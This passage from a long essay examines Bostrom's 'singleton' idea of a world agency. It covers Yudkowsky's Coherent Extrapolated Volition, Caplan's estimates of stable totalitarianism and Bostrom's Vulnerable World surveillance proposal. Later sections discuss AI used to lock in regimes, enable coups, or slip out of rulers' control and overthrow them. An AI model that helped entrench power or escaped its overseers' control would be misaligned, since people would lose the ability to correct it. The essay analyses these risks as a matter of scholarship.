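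An agency with good enough surveillance might also escape the pressure that Buchanan and Keohane relied on to keep officials honest. Information about an institution is usually scattered among many independent groups. Officials cannot tell who knows what, or when someone will combine it, so they have a reason to behave well even though they know more than any one critic. Bostrom thought that advances in surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton form. A world agency with those tools could find out what its critics knew, and they would lose their advantage unless they could watch the agency just as closely.

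In work from 2010 summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people should be protected from others' arbitrary power to interfere in their lives. By that standard, even a machine that hardly ever interfered could dominate everyone, because their freedom would depend on its continued restraint.

### Voting among minds that can copy themselves

Some futurists hoped that democracy could supply the missing authority. The sociologist James Hughes argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that democratic governments should make enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone, and he favoured stronger global institutions to regulate dangerous technologies. Voters would authorise this regulation as they do other laws, and could replace politicians who regulated badly. Buchanan and Keohane's doubts about a global public apply to any such plan,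 and emulations would add the problem of deciding who gets a vote.

If every emulation has a vote, a single person can win an election by making copies. After 30 doublings, one emulation becomes more than a billion. If the number doubles every two days, a rate within the range Bostrom considered possible, this takes 60 days, provided that someone pays for the computers.

A legislature could instead give each original person one vote to share among all their copies. Nobody could then gain votes by copying themselves, but after 30 doublings each copy would have less than a billionth of a vote, even if it was conscious and had lived a separate life for decades. If only the founding generation and their direct successors in office could vote, nearly everyone would eventually be excluded. Allocating votes by wealth would give more and more power to the fitness-maximisers, whom the agency is supposed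 to restrain.

Limiting the right to copy would protect the value of each vote, but whoever set the limits could also choose the future electorate. A rule that applied equally to everyone, such as one copy per century, would reduce this danger. Bostrom's policy cannot apply equally, because it is meant to help some kinds of mind multiply more than others.

### Yudkowsky's alternative to a vote

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed having a machine work out what humanity would choose under better conditions. A machine powerful enough to carry out this plan and stop anyone from interfering would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, although Yudkowsky was not responding to Bostrom's proposal.

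The plan depends on a distinction between what people decide and what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his decision but does not give him what he wants. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the choice Fred would make if he knew where the diamond was.

The machine would model people's minds in as much detail as necessary and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then look for wishes that these improved versions of people strongly agreed on. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) later described the aim as discovering the goals people would want on reflection instead of programming in a particular moral theory.

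Yudkowsky wanted the machine to keep track of how reliable its estimates were. He called unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". He used "distance" for how difficult it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The machine would consider how strong and clear a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If the results were too chaotic, it would stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

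This first version could be temporary. Its main task was to find out what humanity wanted to replace it with, which might be a legislature, a constitution, another machine or nothing at all. Yudkowsky hoped it would give people time to grow up. He expected direct votes to take over once people were wise enough to choose what they would want on reflection.

Yudkowsky thought programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and illustrated this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers can build such a machine and sincerely want not to ruin the future. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew in the same position. The American would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, but he might accept advice to include everyone in the world and to extrapolate far enough to correct his own mistakes. Yudkowsky concluded that both sides should follow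 that advice. His argument gives well-meaning rivals a reason to build the same machine without establishing that any of them has the right to. He acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

As a safeguard, a person Yudkowsky called the Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome before the machine started and approve or reject it, but not change it. The programmers could also switch the machine off at that stage, but they could not steer it. If they disliked the outcome, they could try another design, but Yudkowsky would have limited them to about three in all, because with many more they could pick whichever future suited them. Choosing among three would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3).

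### Disagreement and missing consent

People might still disagree after the machine has corrected their mistakes. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this among the plan's main problems, along with the fact that it would be very hard to build. Yudkowsky replied that many quarrels come from errors of fact or poor reasoning, which the extrapolation would remove. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because people who hate each other, such as some Israelis and Palestinians, want opposite things. He expected goodwill to add up, since people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well.

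Better knowledge can also reveal conflicts. Two people who both want a happy future may disagree once they learn that minds could be happy without friendship or art, because only one of them objects to that. Hanson preferred to rely on shared law rather than shared values. Yudkowsky would have let the machine try several distances and two orders of calculation in search of agreement. If these failed, it was to conclude that humanity did not want anything in this sense, and stop. Stopping would be a safe way for a new machine to fail, but it would leave Bostrom's problem unsolved.

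Nearly everyone would probably reject Bostrom's worst scenario, a future without conscious beings. Yudkowsky's low threshold for agreement might still not apply, because he set it only for preventing a narrow range of futures. If competition leads to such a world by default, preventing it means steering away from a very wide range, which would require more agreement. Yudkowsky soon treated these thresholds as provisional, worrying that they would make it too hard to replace a poor first version.

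Even if the machine found a clear answer, nobody would have consented to it. Yudkowsky held that in ordinary life, a politician cannot claim to be carrying out Fred's wishes if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. His reasons were that people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere. A machine might have neither fault, but it would still lack permission. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient will be glad of an operation still has to ask, if the patient is able to answer.

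Yudkowsky admitted that coercion was possible, since a bloc of 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to take away the influence of the other 20%. Christian Rovner, a reader, objected that the machine should not be able to coerce individuals like this. Yudkowsky answered that if he wrote a bill of rights into the machine, he would be taking over the world himself, and that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also argued that a collective process could later choose to give individuals control over their own lives, but that starting with individual control would be irreversible. He conceded that his design was wrong if libertarians were right.

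This defence works only if the collective process leaves its decisions open to change. A majority could make its decision just as hard to reverse by disenfranchising a minority or banning the minority's kind of mind from multiplying. The Last Judge might reject such an outcome, but then everyone would depend on the judgement of one person they had not chosen.

The plan avoids part of the problem of copies. Yudkowsky based the first round on the billions of people then alive, so nobody could gain influence by making copies afterwards. The extrapolated majority could later extend citizenship to other beings, such as chimpanzees, but at first future minds would count only as far as the extrapolated wishes of living people took them into account.

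Yudkowsky did not claim that the result would have any moral authority, and people could disagree with it. He also guessed that the machine would harm people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they needed to work out their own philosophies. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an agency that kept its reasons secret would be presumptively illegitimate. Yudkowsky hoped that any lasting rules would be few and simple enough for everyone to learn, but people would still be unable to check why the machine had chosen them.

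## The risk of permanent totalitarianism, from 2008

An agency that everyone had approved at the start could still become a tyranny. *Existential Risks* had already listed a repressive world regime among the disasters from which humanity might never recover. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, asked how long such a regime could last. He had posted extracts on the economics website Econlib in 2005. The chapter is mainly about why past totalitarian regimes ended and what could make future ones last. Caplan treats world government as one of several risk factors and replies to Bostrom on singletons in a footnote.

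The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Caplan reasoned that totalitarianism probably doesn't count as a global catastrophic risk if it is bound to collapse quickly. But if those regimes ended early by luck, future dictators might learn how to avoid the same fate. The result would be stable totalitarianism, meaning total state control of society that lasts for a very long time because nothing inside or outside can end it.

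### Why earlier regimes ended

Caplan took his definition from the historian Richard Pipes. A totalitarian regime has an official ideology that covers all of life, a single party under one leader, police terror, party control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Caplan traced all these features to the aim of remaking human nature. People do not want to change that much, so rulers threaten them and make the threats believable by carrying them out on a huge scale. By the estimates he cited, the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. He noted that authoritarian governments, which control less of life, have been far more durable.

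Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years, but it fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals had favoured a less aggressive policy. Caplan saw every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled until he died.

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems changed because their successors wanted something different. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. He also revealed that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised the party. Other leading Communists later removed him and suppressed discussion of the party's mistakes, but they did not bring back mass murder. As they aged, they had more trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead them. In 1985 they appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev,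 whose moderate reforms escaped his control, and by 1991 the Soviet Union was gone. China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and after a brief power struggle Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands and moved towards a market economy.

Caplan argued that these systems ended because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth for them, and not, as is commonly believed, because they did not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. A more ruthless party might have prevented reform. The Politburo could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

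The new leaders had lost faith largely because they could compare their countries with freer ones, where people were plainly richer and happier. High officials were especially likely to see this firsthand. A totalitarian state could shield its future leaders from foreign ideas by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it would then stop learning from other countries, and might eventually fall so far behind that they could overthrow it at little risk.

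A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. There would be no freer country to envy and no rival to fear, so it could stagnate without endangering itself. Caplan thought stagnation might even help it, because officials can enforce a ban on all change more easily than a ban on only the changes that threaten the regime.

### Technology and the problem of succession

Caplan thought surveillance technology would help a regime catch dissidents but would probably not help it last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Senior officials who had kept their doubts to themselves later ended the system, and watching ordinary citizens more closely would not have exposed them.

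He was more worried about technologies that could find or prevent private doubts. Brain scans might identify sceptics before they rose through the party. New psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. A regime could use genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the party, or breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. After a few generations, a sceptic would have very little chance of reaching the top. Such a regime might kill far fewer people than Stalin's did, because nobody would want to disobey.

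Caplan may distinguish too sharply between watching people and reading their minds. An official who doubts the system usually has to confide in someone before he can change it, so recording every private conversation among senior officials would expose some doubters. Surveillance of the elite could therefore help with succession even if surveillance of everyone else did not.

Life extension would also help a totalitarian regime last, because a leader who never aged would rarely need a successor. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Caplan gave an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia. The next guest, Anders Sandberg of Oxford University, disagreed.

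Caplan did not want to ban any of these technologies, since they also have enormous benefits. He preferred to leave them to individuals and to watch governments closely. He argued that parents who could choose their children's genes would choose differently from one another, while a government might choose conformity for everyone.

### A 5% chance

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge during the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. He gave one overall figure and four that depend on other developments.

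| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and reproductive freedom prevails | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not decrease in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan based these figures on his reading of history, not on a model or data set. He called the exercise guesswork but thought that numbers clarify disagreements and force people to revise their views consistently when new evidence arrives.

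Caplan's figures show that political unification worried him more than government control of genetic screening. He estimated that a totalitarian world government was 250 times as likely if the world united as if the number of countries did not fall, but only a little over three times as likely under government control of screening as under reproductive freedom. Such a government requires a united world, so nearly all of the 5% overall probability must come from futures in which the world unites. If the probability in those futures is 25%, Caplan must have thought there was about a one in five chance of unification.

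Caplan did not seem frightened by his own estimate. After reading the finished book, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in it that concerned him. A 5% risk spread evenly over 1,000 years amounts to about 0.4% in an 80-year lifetime, far more than most people's risk of dying in a plane crash. But he expected world government to emerge gradually over a few centuries, so he may have thought people alive in 2008 were in little danger.

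80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes serious obstacles to permanent totalitarianism. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate its rivals and internal resistance, and prevent political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing all this.

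### What permanence requires

Small yearly risks add up over 1,000 years. The table assumes that a regime has the same chance of collapse every year.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.7% | Practically never | Practically never |
| 1% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | Practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

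Caplan's examples suggest that the historical rate was closer to the top of this table. Counting the Soviet Union from 1917 to Stalin's death in 1953, Nazi Germany from 1933 to 1945 and China from 1949 to Mao's death in 1976, the three regimes lasted a total of 75 years. All three ended, which gives a rate of 4% a year. With only three cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.8% to 10%. Adding North Korea, which has survived since 1948, lowers the estimate to 2%.

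A totalitarian world government would have to be much more stable than this to justify Caplan's 25%. Even if every world government became totalitarian, a 25% chance of lasting 1,000 years implies a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.14%, nearly 30 times lower than 4%. If only half of them became totalitarian, the risk would have to be about 0.07%. Even Caplan's confidence in an ageless Stalin would not be enough, because an 80% chance of surviving the 65 years or so between Stalin's death and the podcast corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.34%, which would give Stalin only a 3% chance of ruling for 1,000 years.

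Controlling succession could make a totalitarian regime much more likely to last. Suppose that a new leader takes over every 25 years and that each has a one in four chance of being a reformer who dismantles the system. The regime's chance of surviving all 40 successions over 1,000 years is about 1 in 100,000 (0.75^40). If brain scans or genetic tests reduce the chance of a reformer to 1 in 400, the regime's chance of surviving that long rises to about 90%.

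Life extension could achieve nearly as much without any screening. If leaders do not age but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying by accident or murder, the regime can expect one succession instead of 40 in 1,000 years. Its chance of lasting that long is then about 78%, even if each new leader has a one in four chance of being a reformer. This example leaves out leaders who change their minds and ambitious deputies, who would have more reason to plot against a leader they could not outlive.

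World government would remove the risk of being conquered by another country, as Nazi Germany was, and would probably make reformers rarer. Caplan's two remedies therefore reinforce each other, but neither deals with every danger. A civil war, a failed harvest or a disastrous mistake by the leader could still bring down a regime whose officials were all loyal. Caplan thought that totalitarian governments were unusually prone to such mistakes because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

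A regime that lasts 1,000 years is not necessarily permanent. If it has a 0.01% chance of ending each year, it has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. If humanity could recover afterwards and have a future of many millions of years, a tyranny of 1,000 years would be a terrible interruption, but not an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense.

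### What past dictators can tell us

Sandberg had collected data on how long political leaders stay in power, which could in principle show whether age usually ends a dictator's rule. In the discussion of *Against immortality*, an essay about anti-ageing research, one participant found these data only somewhat reassuring, because the average dictator may well lose power fairly soon, but a few might be able to keep it for more than 1,000 years. Records of ordinary dictators would provide little information about those few.

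An example shows how hard it would be to find these few. Suppose that 98 dictators out of 100 have a 5% chance of losing power each year, and that the other two would never lose it if they did not age. After 50 years, nine or ten of the 100 are still in power, and only two of them are the permanent kind. The permanent kind outnumber the others only after 76 years, and almost no ruler in history has held power that long, so old age ends the rule of the exceptional dictators before anyone can tell them apart from the lucky ones.

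The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. Nyrup attributes the difference partly to democratic institutions, which replace leaders regularly. He considers three explanations for the ageing of dictators, including medical advances. If medical advances are the main one, longer lives would entrench dictators further, but not democratic leaders.

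Data on dictatorships have two further limits. Most dictatorships were authoritarian and did not try to remake human nature, so their survival rates may not apply to totalitarian states. All of them also shared the world with other states, so the data cannot directly show how long a regime would last without neighbours.

### Would a singleton become totalitarian?

Very little in Pipes's definition applies to all singletons. A machine that enforced a few background rules would need no official ideology, party or command economy. A world republic could hold elections and leave most of life alone. Even by Caplan's estimate, a united world would have a three in four chance of avoiding a totalitarian regime lasting 1,000 years.

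In a footnote, Caplan wrote that major moves towards world government would happen democratically or not at all. He worried that a democratic world government would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian later, when no free country would be left to show people an alternative. A singleton makes this worse, because anyone who captured it would inherit its power to defeat every internal threat.

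Bostrom had suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the existing system of states does. This would be true if a totalitarian world government could arise without a democratic one coming first, for instance if a country seized power during a technological race. Caplan replied that modern communications would prevent any country from keeping a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this. If he was right, keeping countries independent removes almost all of the danger, but otherwise their independence may last only until one of them gets far enough ahead.

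Countries can also become tyrannies without uniting. All the regimes Caplan studied arose in a world of many states. He also took seriously the scenario in George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three totalitarian powers are permanently at war. Their elites have no freer country to envy, and Orwell suggested that having enemies helps keep those elites loyal.

Caplan thought such a world would be less stable the more states it contained, because a single country that liberalised would make the others look bad. If each state has a 1% chance of liberalising every year, one world state has a 37% chance of getting through a century unchanged, and three states have a 5% chance of all doing so. For ten states the chance is 1 in 23,000, the same as for a single state over 1,000 years. But these figures assume that states liberalise independently and that the first to do so can defend itself against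 the others.

### A reason to build what Caplan feared

Eleven years after Caplan's chapter, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gave a new argument for strong global governance that did not depend on posthuman evolution. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (only moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could put it back.

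Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder even if they were certain to be caught. That would be more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Deterrence would not stop them, and no government could remove all the glass, metal and batteries.

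The hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its most important problems of cooperation, and people and governments have widely varying motives. Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis was true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false.

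Changing people's motives would be hard, so Bostrom considered the other two conditions. In a scenario he called the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears around their neck a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output. For dangers that come from states, such as a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first, Bostrom thought that only effective global governance would work. A world with both would be safe from most black balls, but it would have no outside rivals and almost no privacy.

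Bostrom acknowledged that a system built for emergencies could become "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who wanted to use it. To reduce this danger, he suggested requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system could operate, and letting officials see only the information they needed. He also argued that a careful project begun in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely if it prevented a more reckless one during a crisis. He did not conclude whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall.

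A democratic government that builds such a system may find the safeguards hard to maintain. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different political regimes and found that the features that help authoritarianism, including centralised data, too much reliance on automation and gaps in oversight, do not depend neatly on the type of regime. These features also do not require especially advanced or accurate AI.

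Caplan had anticipated the general form of Bostrom's argument. He warned that exaggerated fears of doom could lead people to create a world government that later turned totalitarian. He accepted that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, but he thought history showed that people underrate moderation and inaction. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that extreme cases are a poor guide to policy.

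Caplan puts the probability of lasting totalitarianism at 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and 25% if there is one world government. If such a regime is as bad as extinction, these figures imply that unification is worth the risk only if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least about 25 percentage points. Ord's estimate implied a risk of 84% over 1,000 years, so a world government that removed a third of that risk would be worth it. If the risk from all other causes is only 10%, no world government could reduce it enough.

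Bostrom's definition of devastation covers disasters much less severe than extinction. It includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. People could probably recover from a disaster on that scale, but not from permanent totalitarianism. A black ball that could do only this much damage would therefore be a weaker reason to risk such a regime than one that could kill everyone.

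### Supporters who never lose faith

When Caplan wrote about screening officials for doubts, he assumed that a regime would still need human officials. AI could change this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that a regime can hardly ensure the permanent loyalty of human supporters, but could much more easily ensure that of AI supporters. It argues that a global government with such help and no competitors could keep the same constitution for an extremely long time. It refers readers to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" for the best extended discussion of lock-in, in which some values or institutions can no longer be changed.

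Digital storage makes it easy to preserve a regime's goals. Suppose that a regime keeps its goals in five places, that each copy has an independent 1% chance of being lost in any year, and that engineers replace lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion, and the chance of this happening within a million years is about 1 in 10,000. Written constitutions can be copied just as safely, but later judges and officials may reinterpret them or stop enforcing them. A machine that kept the founders' goals could keep interpreting and enforcing the rules as the founders intended. This would go further than Caplan's brain scans, which could only help a regime choose among people who might later change.

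Loyal machines could also make it easier to seize power. A coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 50 people and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, the plot has an 8% chance of staying secret. If machines replace all but five of them, the chance rises to 77%. Caplan expected world government to come about democratically or not at all, but a small group that took over a powerful country this way would not need public support to keep control of it.

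Dictators have also needed their subjects' labour. In a footnote, Bostrom considered a ruler with a centralised AI police force and robots that could do most human jobs. Mass killing would no longer cause a revolt or wreck the economy, so one restraint on today's rulers would disappear. He added that such a ruler would have less reason to kill people, since the police could keep him in power without it and automation could make everyone rich.

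*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Governments cannot threaten AI agents or force them to confess, and the agents may develop in ways that nobody can predict or correct. Authoritarian states that compete for technological leadership also expose themselves to booms and busts in the global economy, and automation may leave many of their citizens unemployed and angry. A world government would have no foreign competitors, so it could avoid some of these pressures by slowing its economy. But if its power depended on AI, slowing the economy would not solve the problem of controlling the AI agents.

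The two views therefore differ mainly over whether rulers will be able to make AI reliably loyal. If they can, they may never again have to worry about a reformer like Khrushchev or Gorbachev. If they can't, AI might overthrow them, but that would not necessarily return power to the people.

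## Stagnation and the loss of variety

A world agency could do lasting harm without oppressing anyone. It might slow discovery, leave people with fewer ways to live, or decay because no rival could replace it. Each of these could happen alone. For example, an agency could spend lavishly on science while allowing only one kind of society, or tolerate every kind of society while its own laws and courts got worse.

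### From Kant to an empire among the stars

Immanuel Kant feared that a single world government would bring both uniformity and decay. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose their force as the territory under one government grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate states, although he thought they would be in a condition of war unless a federation restrained them. In the essay's *First Supplement*, he argued that harmony arises from people's discord, even against their will. Differences of language and religion keep peoples apart and give them pretexts for war, but Kant expected that as culture advanced, these differences would lead to a peace based on a balance between vigorously competing powers.

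Kant blamed decay on the size of the territory. Size matters less now that an order can cross the Earth in a fraction of a second, but it would matter again across interstellar distances.

The argument about discovery is older. David Hume wrote in the 1740s that nothing favours learning more than a number of neighbouring, independent states connected by trade and diplomacy. The states try to match each other's achievements, and their small size limits the power of any one authority. They also examine each other's work critically, so people in one country are likely to challenge an error that has become popular in another.

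*Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) quotes Hume's passage, but its "empire" is a civilisation that spreads from star to star and uses ever more resources, not a world government. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, contrasted it with a "city-state" that stays near its home star and makes better use of what it has. He argued that natural selection gave living things the urge to fill every niche, and that minds that no longer reproduced biologically would have little reason to keep it. They would not need to expand for energy either, because fusion in a star converts less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, while the gravity of a burnt-out star offers at least ten times as much. Ćirković cites Bostrom on existential risks and thanks him for discussions, but never mentions a singleton.

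One of Bostrom's premises is also affected, because if advanced civilisations lost the urge to expand, a singleton would have no race to colonise space to prevent. But in Hanson's model of that race, only a few colonists need to want to expand. If their descendants inherit the wish, they will eventually hold most of the territory. Ćirković thought the race would be so wasteful that civilisations would commit themselves early to avoiding it, and he mentioned a suggestion that city-states might contain any would-be empire. A commitment that bound every member forever would be close to a singleton, as would a city-state with one government and no neighbour strong enough to challenge it.

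Ćirković also observed that history has produced countless city-states but no more than two dozen empires. He called his historical argument the weakest in the paper. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, an earlier paper that makes the same comparison, calls any such analogy with human history doubtful.

### Divided Europe and united China

Economic historians have developed Hume's argument in much more detail. In *The European Miracle* (1981), Eric Jones contrasted Europe's many medium-sized states with the large empires of Asia. He argued that competition between states restrained Europe's rulers, encouraged innovation and made private property more secure, and that this eventually led to the Industrial Revolution. A shared Christian heritage made the competition sharper and more useful.

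Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), considered the lasting absence of a European empire the single most important precondition for modern economic growth. Rome at its height ruled more than 80% of Europe's population, but no later power has ruled much more than 20%. Scheidel examined seven occasions between the sixth and early nineteenth centuries when an empire on Rome's scale might have returned, from the eastern Roman reconquest to Napoleon. He found no small, plausible change in events that would have restored one on any of these occasions. He argued that historians' many rival explanations for Europe's rise, including overseas trade, a scientific culture and constant war, all depend on Europe having stayed divided.

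The best-known example of an empire halting something by decree is the long sea voyages that China's Ming dynasty began in the early fifteenth century. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, reports Scheidel's view that the voyages were a textbook case of monopolistic decision making. The court launched them at enormous expense and ended them when its political preferences changed. Scheidel says they brought no tangible material benefit, so ending them may have been sensible. The danger was that one court could decide for the whole empire, whereas when a European ruler gave up exploring, rivals could continue.

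Europe's political division also helped new ideas survive. Koyama summarises the economic historian Joel Mokyr's argument that thinkers could escape persecution by moving to another state, and that conservatives in different states could not coordinate to suppress new ideas. Scholars across the continent also shared a learned culture, so they could read and criticise one another's work. In China, the Qing state often persecuted intellectuals.

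A strange but valuable project is more likely to find support when there are more rulers. If each ruler has a 20% chance of supporting it, the project has a 20% chance of going ahead under a single ruler. With ten rulers who decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 89%. But, as with the ten agencies discussed earlier, having more rulers also makes it more likely that one of them will back something that ruins everyone.

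Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong's *Before and Beyond Divergence* disputes the usual reading of the European case. Wong's summary for History News Network, *Why Did China Fall Behind Europe?*, concludes that Europe succeeded "despite rather than because of political competition". Europe was poor for much of its history because it was at war. China was more often united and peaceful, so it developed large markets and a finer division of labour. Constant conflict happened to push European manufacturers towards methods that used more machinery, but their cost advantage became clear only after 1750. Before then, the Qing emperors' policy of low taxes, more farming and free internal trade would have seemed sensible anywhere.

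Rosenthal and Wong still treat political division as part of the cause, since it led to the wars that encouraged the use of machinery, but they reject the idea that competition between states was generally good for growth. Their picture of a peaceful China needs some qualification. Koyama notes that wars were more frequent in Europe, but that the most devastating premodern wars took place in China.

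A reviewer in Reason asks why, if division is the key to innovation, it took so long to produce results. Nearly 1,300 years passed between the fall of the western Roman Empire in 476 and the divergence after 1750. Scheidel can answer that division was necessary but not sufficient, which protects his thesis but makes it less useful for predicting how much or how soon a divided posthuman world would gain. Koyama, who has argued for the importance of fragmentation, concedes that nobody yet knows how much it mattered.

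### What one comparison can show

Europe differed from China in so many ways that comparing the two cannot establish which difference was decisive. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, accepts Scheidel's main thesis but insists that a general theory has to work for other places and periods too. Some of the evidence comes from China itself, where thinkers founded Confucianism, Taoism and several other schools during the Warring States period, before the first unification. The historian Kenneth Chase found that gunpowder weapons developed rapidly when China was divided and hardly at all when it was united. Turchin also cites classical Greece, medieval northern Italy and the Hanseatic League of trading cities.

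The Scholar's Stage's *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?* holds theories about representative government to a similar standard. It points out that Warring States China and civil-war Japan also had many states under pressure from several sides, and elites who could easily move between them. These cases strengthen the link between division and invention, but none of them led to an industrial revolution, so division alone cannot be enough to produce one. Size mattered too, since rich Greek and Italian city-states attracted predatory neighbours and eventually could not afford to defend themselves.

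Even a well-established historical pattern might not apply to a singleton. Competition between states gave inventors many possible patrons, let people leave, and made rulers fear conquest, but these conditions could in principle exist separately. A singleton could provide different patrons and places to move to, but it could not allow its regions to conquer one another. Labaree (2020), in *Escape from Rome*, a commentary on Scheidel's book, gives an example of competition without conquest. American colleges competed for students and money where there was no strong state or dominant church, and the resulting system came to lead the academic world. If discovery mostly needs this kind of competition, a singleton could accommodate it.

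Turchin thinks the threat of destruction matters more than this. In his account, nobles resist contributing to the state, rulers want absolute power and commoners would rather not pay taxes. War forces these groups to cooperate, because states where they don't cooperate disappear, as Poland-Lithuania did when its neighbours divided it in the eighteenth century. He calls this elimination of states the most powerful mechanism, but he considers the imitation of successful states equally important and perhaps more common. Imitation does not require a war, though rulers may be slower to imitate when they have nothing to fear.

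Turchin's mechanism is also the kind of selection that Bostrom wanted a singleton to stop. It favoured science and more capable states in early modern Europe, but under other conditions it might favour states that abolished leisure. European history is therefore much better evidence that rivalry speeds up invention than that posthumans would like the resulting societies. A singleton might also stagnate more than a united China did, because China still had nomadic rivals on its northern frontier and a singleton would have none.

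The harm from slower discovery depends on whether discovery eventually resumes or catches up. Suppose a civilisation can grow a millionfold before it reaches the limits of its resources. With continuous compounding, this takes about 690 years at 2% a year and about 1,380 years at 1%. The extra 690 years are less than 0.1% of the lifetime of a civilisation that lasts a million years. Slow progress would therefore be a serious loss to people alive during the delay, but only a nearly permanent halt would compare with the disasters Bostrom wanted to avoid.

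### Variety without competition

Competition can reduce variety as well as create it. The spread of farming eliminated most hunter-gatherer societies, and Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario would eliminate most of the activities people enjoy. Assadi mentions the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. For thousands of years no farming society could reach them by ship, so they did not have to compete with one. A singleton might similarly protect unusual ways of life by keeping stronger neighbours out.

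Bostrom wrote that a singleton need not have a uniform culture. The risk is that its mistakes would apply everywhere. If one country bans a harmless kind of mind, people elsewhere can still create it and show that the fears were groundless, but a worldwide ban might prevent anyone from ever finding out.

Separate states do not always provide this check. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and cheaper energy would make these countries more competitive. A costly policy can thus last for decades despite competition between states. Hanson also uses nuclear power as an example, and blames strict, globally coordinated regulation for greatly increasing its cost.

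### Could an agency allow only harmless competition?

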